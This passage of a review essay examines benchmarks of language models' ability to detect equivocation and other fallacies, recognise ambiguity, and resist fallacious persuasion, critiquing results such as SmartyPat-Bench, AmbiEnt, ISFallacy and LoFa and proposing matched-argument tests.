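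Models did badly on equivocation. *Beyond Logical Forms* divides the fallacies into eight with a clear structure and five that depend more on meaning and context, including equivocation. Accuracy was on average 22% lower for the second group, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, identified no equivocations. The problem with placeholders would lead one to expect this. Any useful pattern for equivocation has to mention a change of meaning, so a model can match an argument to it only if it has already noticed the change.

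### SmartyPat-Bench

The most detailed results on equivocation come from *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which uses jokes from r/ShittyAskScience, a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately bad science questions. The researchers reviewed the 2,500 most upvoted posts and kept 502. Two of them independently chose all the labels that applied to each post from a list of 14 fallacies, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they disagreed.

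In the AAAI 2026 version, Xu and colleagues count 621 labels, of which 189 (30.4%) are equivocation, second only to false premise. One of the equivocations is "If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon?" The reader has to fill in the argument, which is something like "Smoking cures salmon, whatever cures a thing is good for it, so smoking can't be so bad." "Cures" means "preserves" in the first premise and "heals" in the second.

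This is easy to see through, like the joke about being too hot to freeze. The labels are also debatable in borderline cases. Xu and colleagues use the term "nominal fallacy" for taking a figure of speech literally. In their example, someone asks how the world can not revolve around him if he is his father's "sun". Since "sun" is also a pun on "son", a model could reasonably call this equivocation.

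To measure false alarms, Xu and colleagues added 502 harmless sentences of similar length from C4 and FineWeb, two large collections of web text. Nine models then classified each item as containing a logical error or not. If a model detected an error, it also listed the types that applied, with the most relevant first.

The nine models' F1 scores for detection ranged from 0.845 to 0.934, with DeepSeek V3 highest and Grok-2 second at 0.921. All nine caught almost every fallacy, so nearly all of their errors were false alarms. Claude 3.7, for instance, objected that the rule in "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" was too general.

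Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are worse at detecting fallacies because they overanalyse. Their data support this only weakly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, came third, while three of the bottom four (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) are not reasoning models. Comparing models from the same company is more informative. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did clearly worse than V3, and Claude 3.7 did slightly worse with extended thinking than without it (0.863 against 0.873), but o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. Since there are only three pairs and their results are mixed, there may be no general effect.

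The claim that reasoning models are better at naming the type of fallacy has better support. Xu and colleagues gave a model 1/i points if the label in position i of its list was correct and took away 1/i if it was wrong. If a post has one correct label and a model lists it with two wrong ones, the model gets about 0.17 (1 − 1/2 − 1/3) for putting the correct label first and about −0.83 for putting it second. All nine models had negative totals over the 502 posts, from −8 for o3-mini to −305 for Llama 3.1, but the reasoning model scored higher in all three pairs. A short list loses fewer points, which helped o3-mini, but this can't explain the other two pairs, because R1 gave about as many labels as V3, and Claude 3.7 gave more with extended thinking than without.

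Xu and colleagues also report how often models listed each type of fallacy when they should have. For equivocation, this ranged from 51% to 89%.

| Model | Share of the 189 equivocations it labelled as such | Labels it gave in total (correct number: 621) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 1,405 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84% | 1,414 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 81% | 1,836 |
| Claude 3.7 | 66% | 1,510 |
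| GPT-4o | 60% | 1,382 |
| o3-mini | 60% | 1,139 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58% | 1,416 |
| Grok-2 | 56% | 1,294 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% | 1,465 |

The average for equivocation is 67%, close to the averages for false premise (69%) and false analogy (72%) on the same posts. So equivocation was not unusually hard in this test, although it was for GPT-4.1-mini on LOGIC. The difference is probably due in part to the tests' rules, since models had to give a single answer on LOGIC but could list several on SmartyPat-Bench. There they gave between 2.3 and 3.7 labels per post, when the correct average was 1.2.

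These percentages measure recall, so a model can score well by overusing the label. The number of labels does not explain the whole ranking, since Llama gave more labels than R1 but found far fewer equivocations. But without knowing how often each model used the label wrongly, we can't tell how much to trust it when it labels a text as equivocation. A correct label also doesn't prove that the model found the right word and its two senses, and Xu and colleagues leave testing explanations to future work.

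They also used a logic program to generate more sentences for 11 of the 14 types. They left out equivocation because a model could already write good examples of it from a simple request, so all their results on equivocation come from the Reddit posts.

### How many flags would be false

Half of the items in SmartyPat-Bench are fallacious, but perhaps one passage in twenty in a serious essay contains an equivocation. The same model's precision would therefore be much lower on essays, and the published scores are enough to estimate how much lower.

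If a test has N fallacious items and N harmless ones, a model that flags every fallacious item and has a false positive rate of f raises N true flags and fN false ones. Its F1 score is then 2 ÷ (2 + f), so f = 2 ÷ F1 − 2. On these assumptions, DeepSeek V3's F1 score of 0.934 implies a false positive rate of about 0.14. Given 100 passages, of which 5 equivocate, the model would flag all 5 and about 13 of the other 95.

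| Model | F1 | Implied false positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.934 | 14% | 5 | 13 | 27% |
| Grok-2 | 0.921 | 17% | 5 | 16 | 23% |
| o3-mini | 0.891 | 24% | 5 | 23 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.873 | 29% | 5 | 28 | 15% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 0.863 | 32% | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Lowest of the nine | 0.845 | 37% | 5 | 35 | 13% |

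If a model missed 2% of the fallacies, its false positive rate would be two or three points lower than the table shows, which changes little. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 5% and the F1 score on SmartyPat-Bench would have to reach about 0.97.

An author might accept 13 false flags to catch 5 real equivocations, especially in a short, important essay. Most people would stop reading the flags if 35 of them were false. Even the best of these models would be useless as an automatic filter, because it would reject nearly three sound passages for every bad one.

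There are several reasons not to treat these numbers as a forecast. One is that the wording of the prompt may have inflated the false alarms. Xu and colleagues introduced the task as one about sentences with logical errors, then asked whether each sentence contained one. A model that takes this introduction at face value will find an error whether or not there is one. Pan and colleagues deliberately avoided this in one of their prompts by saying that the text could be either reasonable or fallacious. Rerunning SmartyPat-Bench with that one line of the prompt changed would show how much of the problem comes from the models rather than the wording.

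The calculation also counts a flag for any of the 14 fallacies as a flag for equivocation. The objection to the flat board had nothing to do with double meanings. A model asked only about equivocation might raise fewer false alarms, or it might find second meanings everywhere, since most common words have them. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the models labeled harmless sentences as equivocation, which is the figure needed to tell.

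The test's most serious weakness is that its harmless sentences were ordinary sentences from the web, and advice about surfboards, for example, is hardly an argument. A sound argument contains more that a model could mistake for a fallacy, such as unstated premises and ambiguous words, so the false positive rate on real essays could easily be higher. The near-perfect recall is also less impressive because a model could get most of the items right by telling joke questions from normal prose, without finding any flaw in the reasoning.

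### Matched arguments

A better test would use pairs of arguments that share their key words and nearly everything else, with one sound and the other equivocal. Here is a made-up pair:

- The licence lets anyone change and share this program, so the program is free. Nobody pays for something that is free. So nobody pays for this program.
- The company charges nobody for this program, so the program is free. Nobody pays for something that is free. So nobody pays for this program.

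The first argument equivocates, because the licence makes the program free in the sense of unrestricted, while the second sentence is about price. The other argument is sound. A model that flags "free" because it is a common textbook example of equivocation would flag both arguments, and a model that considers only their form would pass both. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the first argument and passes the second. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, and flagging everything would get none right.

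A third version would test whether the model mistakes a harmless ambiguity for an equivocation. Suppose the text says that the licence makes the program free, that its makers hand out free stickers at conferences, and that anyone may therefore change the program. "Free" has two senses here, but the conclusion depends only on the first, so the model should not flag an equivocation.

This design avoids two difficulties with the existing datasets. The experimenter knows the answer in advance, as with the planted errors Carlsmith suggests, so annotators don't have to vote on it. Each argument also states why the program is called free, which addresses Stoneham's point that readers often can't identify an equivocation without knowing why the author believes the premises. The researchers should ask the model to name the word, its two senses and the step that fails, and count a flag as correct only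 if all three are right. They should also put some of the pairs in longer texts, with the two uses of the word several pages apart, because none of the tests described here uses a text nearly as long as an essay.

The test would also need current models, because all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can probably name fallacies more accurately, but it is harder to guess whether they raise fewer false alarms. On SmartyPat-Bench, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 better at labelling equivocations but slightly more likely to flag harmless sentences as fallacious.

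## Whether models recognise that a term has more than one meaning

The argument "this program's licence makes it free, so nobody pays for it" relies on two meanings of "free". To flag it for the right reason, a model has to distinguish the two meanings, identify which one each clause uses, and detect that the conclusion follows only if the meanings are the same. A model that can't distinguish them might still flag the argument by luck, or because the conclusion looks false, but it won't detect equivocation reliably.

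Detecting equivocation takes more than distinguishing a term's meanings, because ambiguity does no harm when the conclusion depends on only one of them. Research on ambiguity mostly tests whether models can distinguish meanings, and much less often whether they can tell when the difference matters to an argument.

### Ambiguity and what follows from a sentence

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing both in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, meaning that different readings of a sentence lead to different labels.

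In one pair, the first sentence is "John and Anna are married" and the second is "John and Anna are not a couple." The second contradicts the first if they are married to each other, but if the first means only that each of them is married, the second could be true or false, and the label is neutral. Of nine crowdworkers who had to choose a single label, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the first sentence included "married to each other", all nine chose contradiction.

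This definition suits the study of equivocation because it excludes ambiguities that don't affect an inference. But AmbiEnt tests only one inference at a time, and an equivocation usually involves two. Suppose someone argues that John is married and Anna is married, so John and Anna are married, so they are a couple. A model could identify both readings of "John and Anna are married" and still accept the argument if it didn't detect that the first step supports one reading and the second requires the other.

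Liu and colleagues gave language models three tests, using only the ambiguous pairs. In the first, they told the model that an ambiguity affected the answer, showed it four worked examples, and asked it to write out the readings and the label that each one leads to. GPT-4 did best, but crowdworkers accepted only 32% of its answers, compared with about 90% of the readings in the dataset. The sample was 50 pairs, so GPT-4's true rate could easily be between 20% and 45%. Two linguistics students wrote most of the dataset's readings and a researcher then revised them, so the 90% doesn't measure how well a person would do the task alone.

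Some of the accepted answers were not very informative. For example, the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" leaves open whether following his dreams is his mother's advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT disambiguated it by adding "and therefore does follow his dreams" in one version and "does not" in the other. Each addition forces a different reading, but neither shows a writer which phrase to rewrite.

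In the second test, models had to judge whether statements such as "this can only mean X" were true of an ambiguous sentence. GPT-4 got 63% right, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it answered "true" when asked whether the sentence could mean either one, whether it could *only* mean the first, and whether it could *only* mean the second. A general tendency to answer "true" would produce this pattern, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4 failed to recognise the two readings.

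The last test used a model's predictions of what comes next in a text, not its answers to questions. A model passed if its predictions after an ambiguous sentence were closer to its predictions after each true reading than to those after a similar sentence with one noun changed. FLAN-T5, an older model, passed 81% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance, even though crowdworkers had accepted none of the readings it wrote. This suggests that a model can be sensitive to an ambiguity without being able to describe it.

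Liu and colleagues also looked for ambiguous political claims, using a small model they had trained to predict every label that fits a pair of sentences. Another model paraphrased each of 200 claims five times, and the small model compared each claim with its paraphrases. A paraphrase often keeps only one of a claim's meanings, so they flagged a claim as ambiguous if any of its five comparisons got more than one label. This caught 88.8% of the claims whose ambiguity a fact-checker had mentioned, but its precision was 12.4%, or about seven false flags for every correct one.

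Some of the "false" flags were real ambiguities that the fact-checkers had not mentioned. For example, one politician said that Rhode Island was "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest. The precision figure is therefore probably too low, although nobody measured by how much. An editor might still not want all of these flags, because a real ambiguity may not mislead anyone.

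### What models answer and what probes can read

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, tested whether models recognise ambiguity or just well-known ambiguous sentences. They altered 40 textbook-style examples to make AmbAdv, an adversarial set of 1,529 sentences. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either of them could have the telescope. The sentence stays ambiguous if "binoculars" replaces "telescope", but not if "book" does, since nobody uses a book to see. A model that has only memorised the original will tend to call all three ambiguous.

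The researchers asked four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, whether the sentences were ambiguous. On the part of the set built from ambiguous words, as in "Yesterday I went to the bank", the models' average accuracy over eight prompts ranged from 27% to 49%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. One model, Gemma, answered yes to almost every question, so its score mostly reflects how many of the sentences were ambiguous.

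Karamolegkou and colleagues then used linear probes to study two of the models, Llama 3 and Gemma. At each layer, a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, here "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe works on sentences it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about the label, whether or not the model uses that information.

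Probes that read the last noun in the sentence were right at least 90% of the time from about the fifth layer on. Probes that read the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, reached 85–90% from the twelfth layer. When the researchers asked the models directly about sentences with this kind of grammatical ambiguity, Llama 3 was right 46% of the time and Gemma 53%. Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity but don't use it well in their answers.

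That conclusion may be too strong, because the probes used only 142 sentences, all variants of the one about the telescope. A probe could do well on those sentences by separating things people look through, such as binoculars, from things they don't, such as a book. Any decent model represents that difference, and it could do so without representing ambiguity. The ambiguity in the telescope sentence is also grammatical, so the result is only weak evidence about words with two meanings. A more convincing experiment would train the probe on telescope sentences and test it on sentences like the one about the bank.

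The readings that the models wrote contain evidence of memorisation. Given "The guy saw the girl with the telescope", Qwen 2.5 explained that the "man" used a telescope to see the "woman", as in the textbook sentence. Llama 3 made a similar substitution. The models' internal representations also clustered around the original sentence, with ambiguous and unambiguous variants mixed together. Karamolegkou and colleagues say only that the models may rely partly on memorisation. This caution seems right, because "guy" and "man" are near-synonyms and a model might swap them for other reasons.

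### Current models and word senses

Despite the early failures, current models do well at word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 examples, using senses from WordNet, a large lexical database. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%, with no statistically reliable difference between them. When the researchers merged nearly identical senses, all three scored almost 99%.

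Model size explains part of the contrast with AmbAdv. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as big as the models Karamolegkou and colleagues used, scored 59% on the same examples, less than the 62% it would have scored by always choosing the most frequent sense.

Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are upper limits, because the model only has to pick from a list of senses. A model checking an essay would have to think of the senses itself. The 2026 studies don't repeat the AmbiEnt test in which models wrote out the readings, so it is unclear how far current models still fail at it as GPT-4 did. They would probably score much higher than 32%, because they now choose between senses so easily, but that is a guess.

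An equivocation checker also has to compare two uses of a word. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models two sentences containing the same word and asked whether the word had the same meaning in both. In some runs they also gave the models a list of possible senses. The table shows average accuracy when the models explained their reasoning before answering. The clearly distinct senses belong to words such as "bank" and "crane", and the finer ones come from WordNet.

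| Task | Clearly distinct senses | Finer senses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the sense in one sentence, from a list | 92.7% | Not tested |
| Same meaning in both sentences? With a list | 84.9% | 71.4% |
| Same meaning in both sentences? Without a list | 78.5% | 66.8% |

The task in the bottom row is the closest to checking an essay. The models' errors on it were mostly finding a difference in meaning where there was none, often because the contexts differed slightly. For clearly distinct senses, they recognised 93.5% of the pairs in which the meaning differed but only 66.4% of those in which it was the same. In one example, a model decided that "club" had two senses because one sentence was about a social club and the other about a body that made decisions.

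Most repeated words in an essay keep their meaning, so this bias would produce many false alarms. Suppose a model with these average rates compared 100 pairs of uses, 5 of which differed in meaning. It would flag nearly all 5, along with about 32 of the other 95. The best of the six models, which had an overall accuracy of 89% on this task, would do better. Current frontier models, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test, would probably do better still.

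When annotators reviewed samples of the answers marked wrong, they sided with the model on 76 of 140 about finer senses and 39 of 120 about clearly distinct senses. Where they thought a model had divided the senses wrongly, it had usually made too many distinctions rather than too few (32 cases to none for clearly distinct senses, and 31 to 14 for finer ones).

Asking for more reasoning doesn't reliably help. It improved the averages for clearly distinct senses but slightly lowered them for finer ones, perhaps because a model that explains itself finds more differences to mention. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a related problem, in which reasoning models generate thousands of tokens based on a wrong interpretation of a request, reinforcing the mistake.

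Smaller models did better when they chose the word's sense in each sentence separately, from a list, and their choices were then compared using a simple rule. This raised the smallest Mistral model's score from 61.5% to 82.3%, but made little difference to the largest Llama and DeepSeek models.

### Technical terms with close senses

The financial and river senses of "bank" are unrelated, dictionaries list both, and a few nearby words usually show which one a writer means. Terms that cause confusion in serious arguments tend to have related senses that can both fit the same sentence. Specialists may also disagree about how many senses such a term has.

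On the hardest examples in the word-sense test, the leading models were right only about 66% of the time. These were 307 disputed examples that lexicographers reviewed and Philippov and colleagues kept. The lexicographers often disagreed too, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54, where 1 is perfect. In one example, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", an earlier annotator had taken "study" to mean the investigation. Three lexicographers independently took it to mean the written report, partly because the next sentence mentions a report, and the three leading models also chose that sense. The lexicographers reviewed these examples because versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed the existing labels, so the 66% doesn't apply to close senses in general, but it does suggest that models are least reliable on the examples where experts are also least reliable.

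*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) is closer to a test of technical vocabulary. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an incorrect version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping in related words. For example, they changed the definition of "ontology" so that it described a structure of "the relation" instead of "the terms". They then asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether each definition was correct.

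Most of the models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient, and often accepted a definition after pointing out a problem with it. Someone using it as a checker would need to read its comments as well as its verdict.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but no separate one for the term. If the models didn't see the term, they had little basis for accepting a definition. Deleting a phrase can also leave a definition that is vague but not false. Even a model that knows every definition in the standard could fail to notice when a writer switches from one sense of a term to another.

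A model may also miss an ambiguity because it hasn't learned one of the senses. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about "the national championship". A model that has learned about championships in several sports can recognise that the question is unclear, but a model that has learned about only one will just answer it. The same could happen with a term that a small research community uses in its own way, especially if the everyday sense is far more common in the training data.

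None of these studies tests whether models notice when an argument shifts between close, contested senses of a technical term. Zhou and colleagues leave to future work meanings that depend on a specialist field or the surrounding discussion.

A direct test could use terms whose definitions are disputed within a field, and pairs of passages whose writers have said what they meant by them. Specialists would independently judge whether the term has the same sense in both passages, and their rate of agreement would show how well anyone can do the task. For each term, the experimenters would then write a matched set of sound, equivocal and harmlessly ambiguous arguments, like those about the free program. Each model would have to state the term's senses, say which one each sentence uses, and identify any step that fails.

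Scoring those answers separately would show where a model goes wrong. The experimenters should also run the test with and without a glossary. If models do well only with the glossary, an author could solve much of the problem by defining terms. If they identify the senses correctly but flag harmless changes of sense as often as harmful ones, a glossary won't help, because their difficulty is in following the argument.

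## Whether models notice and resist fallacies when no one asks

Models do much worse than their detection scores suggest when nobody tells them to watch for fallacies. In a 2026 study of six types of fallacy, five models flagged about four in five fallacies when asked, but recognised only about a third in conversation. In another 2026 study, three Llama models gave up correct answers 70–80% of the time after reading up to three equivocating arguments. Neither study shows how models handle equivocation alone, because the first leaves it out and the second mixes it with invented facts.

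### Noticing a fallacy in conversation

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether models recognise fallacies unprompted, using short scenes in Chinese. They contrast these scenes with the isolated examples in earlier benchmarks such as RuozhiBench. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the scenes, and three annotators corrected them and removed clues, such as a remark that a discussion had turned into a "tit-for-tat argument". Their benchmark, ISFallacy, has 1,260 basic scenes, 210 for each of six fallacies: appeal to emotion, faulty generalisation, personal attack, straw man, red herring and false dilemma. Varying the speakers' relationship and personality turns these into about 50,000 scenes, but the main scores appear to come from the basic ones.

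The model plays the person the fallacy is aimed at, and nobody mentions fallacies. In one scene, Anna wants a rare album that belongs to her friend Lynn. She says that she has been through a lot, that the album is like a beam of light to her, and that friends should help each other. The model first replies freely as Lynn. An interviewer, introduced as a close friend, then asks whether Lynn would swap the album and why.

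GPT-4 Turbo then checks whether the replies show that the tested model recognised the fallacy. The tested model doesn't have to name the fallacy and could, for example, reply that feedback from ten customers can't represent a whole market. On a sample of 1,200 replies, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions agreed well with those of human assessors (kappa = 0.83).

| Model | Recognised the fallacy in its free replies | Recognised it there or in the interview | Flagged it when asked |
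|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.6% | 21.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.7% | 27.1% | 94.3% |
| GLM-4 | 14.0% | 31.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 52.7% | 92.9% |

Niu and colleagues compare the average in the middle column, 34.2%, with an average F1 score of 88.5% for detection. But each model's reported detection precision equals its recall, so its F1 should be the same. Instead, F1 is always higher. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, has 94.3% for both precision and recall but an F1 of 97.1%. All five F1 scores fit 2R ÷ (1 + R), where R is recall, which is the formula for F1 when precision is 100%. Precision must be 100% if every text in the test contains a fallacy, because no flag can then be false. Every text probably did contain one, since Niu and colleagues don't mention any fallacy-free scenes.

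If so, the detection results, like those on LOGIC, don't measure false alarms. Recall is also fairer than F1 to compare with the recognition rate, because both are shares of fallacious scenes. Average recall was 80.5%, so the gap is about 46 points, not 54. Some of that gap may come from a tendency to say "yes" when asked about fallacies, as on SmartyPat-Bench.

### Why models let fallacies pass

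It is also unclear how often a model *should* object in these scenes. Few people in Lynn's position would tell an unhappy friend that she was appealing to emotion. In another scene, a manager wants to give the hardest problems to the most experienced staff because they handled such problems more efficiently on earlier projects. The benchmark labels this a faulty generalisation, but many people would call it sensible. Niu and colleagues don't report how people performed in the same roles, so we can't tell whether 34% is low for a polite conversation.

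There is evidence that models let some fallacies pass that they are able to recognise. GPT-4 Turbo's recognition rate rose from about a quarter to 60% when the instructions gave its character a critical personality, and fell to 9% for a submissive character and 5% for an insecure one. The model recognised 38% of the fallacies in scenes of conflict but only 18% in scenes where the speakers were trying to reach a compromise.

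This supports the assistant view, which holds that people need to ask for criticism to get it. An author can easily ask a model to be critical. But a model asked to be critical might also object to sound arguments more often, and only a test that includes sound arguments can show whether it does.

DeepSeek-R1's rate fell sharply under a stricter definition of recognition, which required the model to say that there was a fallacy, name its type, explain the faulty reasoning and specify the condition under which the fallacy occurs. R1 met this standard in 2.1% of its free replies, and in 36.9% of scenes when the interview was included. The lower figure probably reflects conversational norms more than reasoning ability, since people rarely respond to a colleague with a full diagnosis of their fallacy.

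The results for the six fallacies vary too much to estimate a rate for equivocation from them. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 52% of the false dilemmas but only 16% of the appeals to emotion. I would guess that equivocation is nearer the bottom of that range, because it depends on the reader not comparing two uses of a word, whereas a false dilemma states both of its options.

In a scene about whether high schools should teach philosophy, one speaker said it was hard to believe that anyone without a systematic philosophical education could have a correct view of the matter. The model, playing the other speaker, kept its proposal despite this personal attack, but it only repeated the advantages of philosophy lessons and showed no sign of having noticed the attack.

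### From contested opinions to checkable answers

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) introduced LOGICOM, an early test of resistance to fallacies. GPT-3.5 tried to persuade either GPT-4 or another copy of GPT-3.5 of 200 claims, in debates of up to ten rounds. The claims were opposing pairs on 100 controversial topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be legal. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's arguments to include fallacies.

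GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing with 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it used neither fallacies nor a helper. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. The paper's headline result is that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but the agreement rates above give increases of about 28% and 81%.

Revision alone might have made the arguments more persuasive, so Payandeh and colleagues also tried a helper that was told to argue fairly. On average, GPT-4 accepted 28% of the claims only with the fallacious helper, and fewer than 1% only with the fair one. This is good evidence that the content of the revisions mattered. However, GPT-4 may have been responding to made-up facts, because the instructions to the fallacious helper listed "false information" as one of the fallacies it could use. The instructions did not mention equivocation.

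The opposing pairs reveal some errors, although a model that changes its mind about declawing cats has not necessarily made one. A debater with consistent views would accept at most one claim from each pair, or 50% of the total. If the moderator model recorded GPT-4's positions correctly, GPT-4 accepted 67% of the claims, and therefore both sides of at least a third of the topics, in separate debates.

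Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, avoid the problem of contested opinions by using questions with one verifiable answer. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, covering ten fallacies. Equivocation is one of them. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as which country will host the 2022 World Cup. If it doesn't choose Qatar, the test ends.
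2. The model reads a bare false claim, in this case that Brazil will host it. If the model accepts the claim, the test ends, because it has given in without any fallacy.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same fallacy. It answers the original question again after each one, and the test ends if it gives the wrong answer.

Let V be the set of questions that get through the first two steps. Let C be the questions that the model answers correctly after the k-th argument, and U those to which it then replies "don't know". The resistance score is

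LFR@k = |V ∩ (C ∪ U)| ÷ |V|

so LFR@3 is the share of these questions on which three arguments fail to produce a wrong answer. Suppose that 200 questions reach the third step, and that after three arguments the model is right about 120 and unsure about 20. Its LFR@3 is 70%, although it has kept its correct answer on only 60%. The scores below are therefore somewhat generous if resistance means keeping a correct answer.

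| Model | LFR@3 against equivocation | Reported average for all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89.5% |

Equivocation worked better than any other fallacy against all three Llama models. Against the other three models, appeals to authority worked best, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation almost as well as they resisted the average fallacy. So equivocation is a particular weakness of the Llama models, but these results don't show that it is one for language models in general.

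### What the equivocating arguments did

Llama 70B's conversation about the World Cup shows that a model can recognise a change of meaning and still give in to it. The first argument was that Brazil "hosted" the tournament spiritually, through its fans, music and footballing spirit. Llama replied that the host is the country that organises the event and provides the stadiums, and it kept its answer, Qatar. The second argument was that Brazil had supplied over 12% of the players. Llama still chose Qatar, but suggested that Brazil might be the "spiritual host". The third was that a Brazilian broadcaster had held the streaming rights for South America. Llama conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense", and changed its answer to the original question from Qatar to Brazil.

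By then Llama was also praising the persuader's "semantic pivots", but it may only have been repeating the phrase, since the persuader had just called its own argument a "semantic pivot". Llama's first reply is better evidence that it recognized the shift in meaning, because there it stated the ordinary meaning of "host" without help.

These arguments openly give "host" a new sense and pressure the model to accept it. The model can harmlessly agree that Brazil was a host in some extended sense, but it makes a mistake if it then applies that sense to a question that uses the word normally. Other examples in LoFa work the same way. One argument that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust relies on a proposal to "redefine" abundance as structural necessity.

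A shift of meaning in an essay usually differs from the fallacies in LoFa, because the author may not have noticed it and nobody is pressing the reader to agree. A model could do well on LoFa by keeping to ordinary meanings under pressure, and still miss a word that changes its sense between two sections. A model that does badly on LoFa because it is too agreeable could still check a finished draft well.

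Shen and colleagues also examined Llama 8B's internal state in two cases where a fallacy led it to the wrong answer. They converted the state at each layer into the words the model was closest to predicting. Around layers 20 to 25, these were words such as "None" and "neither", and then the wrong answer replaced them. In a case where the model still answered correctly, the same words appeared more weakly, and the right answer emerged at layer 29 instead of layer 23. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between the model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt. That is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples. "None" may also have been a candidate answer, since LoFa's multiple-choice questions include the option "All options are incorrect".

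### Invented facts

The larger problem with LoFa is that its arguments contain invented evidence as well as fallacies. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 made up evidence for the wrong answer, and the models that wrote the arguments received it along with true facts from Wikipedia. For the question about the Earth's crust, it invented a "Granite Analysis Project" that had found the crust to be 55.4% silicon. The claim that Brazil supplied over 12% of the players at the World Cup also looks invented. A model may therefore change its answer because of false evidence rather than an ambiguous word.

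The second step of the test only partly deals with this. It removes questions on which the model changes its answer after a one-sentence assertion, but the arguments are much longer and more confident, are presented up to three times, and include apparent evidence. Any of these differences could change an answer.

Still, invented facts can't easily explain the whole result. The writers received the same material for all ten fallacies, so if only the facts mattered, the ten should have been about equally effective. But Llama 405B scored 93% against circular reasoning and 29% against equivocation. The writers may have relied on the material more for some fallacies than for others, but the published examples suggest that this would make equivocation less effective, if anything. In the arguments about the Earth's crust, the appeals to authority are full of fictitious experts and percentages,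 while the equivocations mostly play on the meaning of "abundant". For the Llama models at least, the redefinitions themselves probably explain much of equivocation's effect.

How well a model resists also depends on which model writes the arguments. When GPT-4 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, GPT-4's own resistance to equivocation on one set of questions rose from 65% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 may write better equivocations or more believable false evidence, but the comparison can't separate the two because GPT-4 replaced it in writing both. A LoFa score therefore measures resistance to one particular model's arguments, and more persuasive arguments could lower it.

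### Whether larger models and reasoning models resist better

Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance consistently improves with scale. This is true of the Llama models' averages over all ten fallacies, but not of equivocation. On equivocation, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on three of the four question sets and about the same on the fourth. The 405B model did only three points better overall than the 8B model, though it is about fifty times the size.

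The screening may explain part of this. A small model that gives in easily will lose many questions at the second step, leaving those it answers most confidently. A larger model may keep more of its less confident answers and then lose them at the third step. The scores for different models therefore cover different questions, and it would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that all of them carried through to the third step.

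In LOGICOM, fallacies swayed GPT-4 far more often than GPT-3.5, whereas on LoFa GPT-4 was the more resistant of the two. The difference might come from the subject matter. A model that knows which country hosted the World Cup can use that fact to reject a bad argument, but it has no such fact to use in a debate about declawing cats. If so, a model that resists fallacies on factual questions may not resist them on contested ones, which include much of the argument about AI alignment.

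The evidence on reasoning training is a little more encouraging. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and pre-training data, but R1 had further training in reasoning. In their free replies on ISFallacy, R1 recognised 36% of the fallacies and V3 recognised 19%. With the interview included, R1 recognised 53% and V3 recognised 37%.

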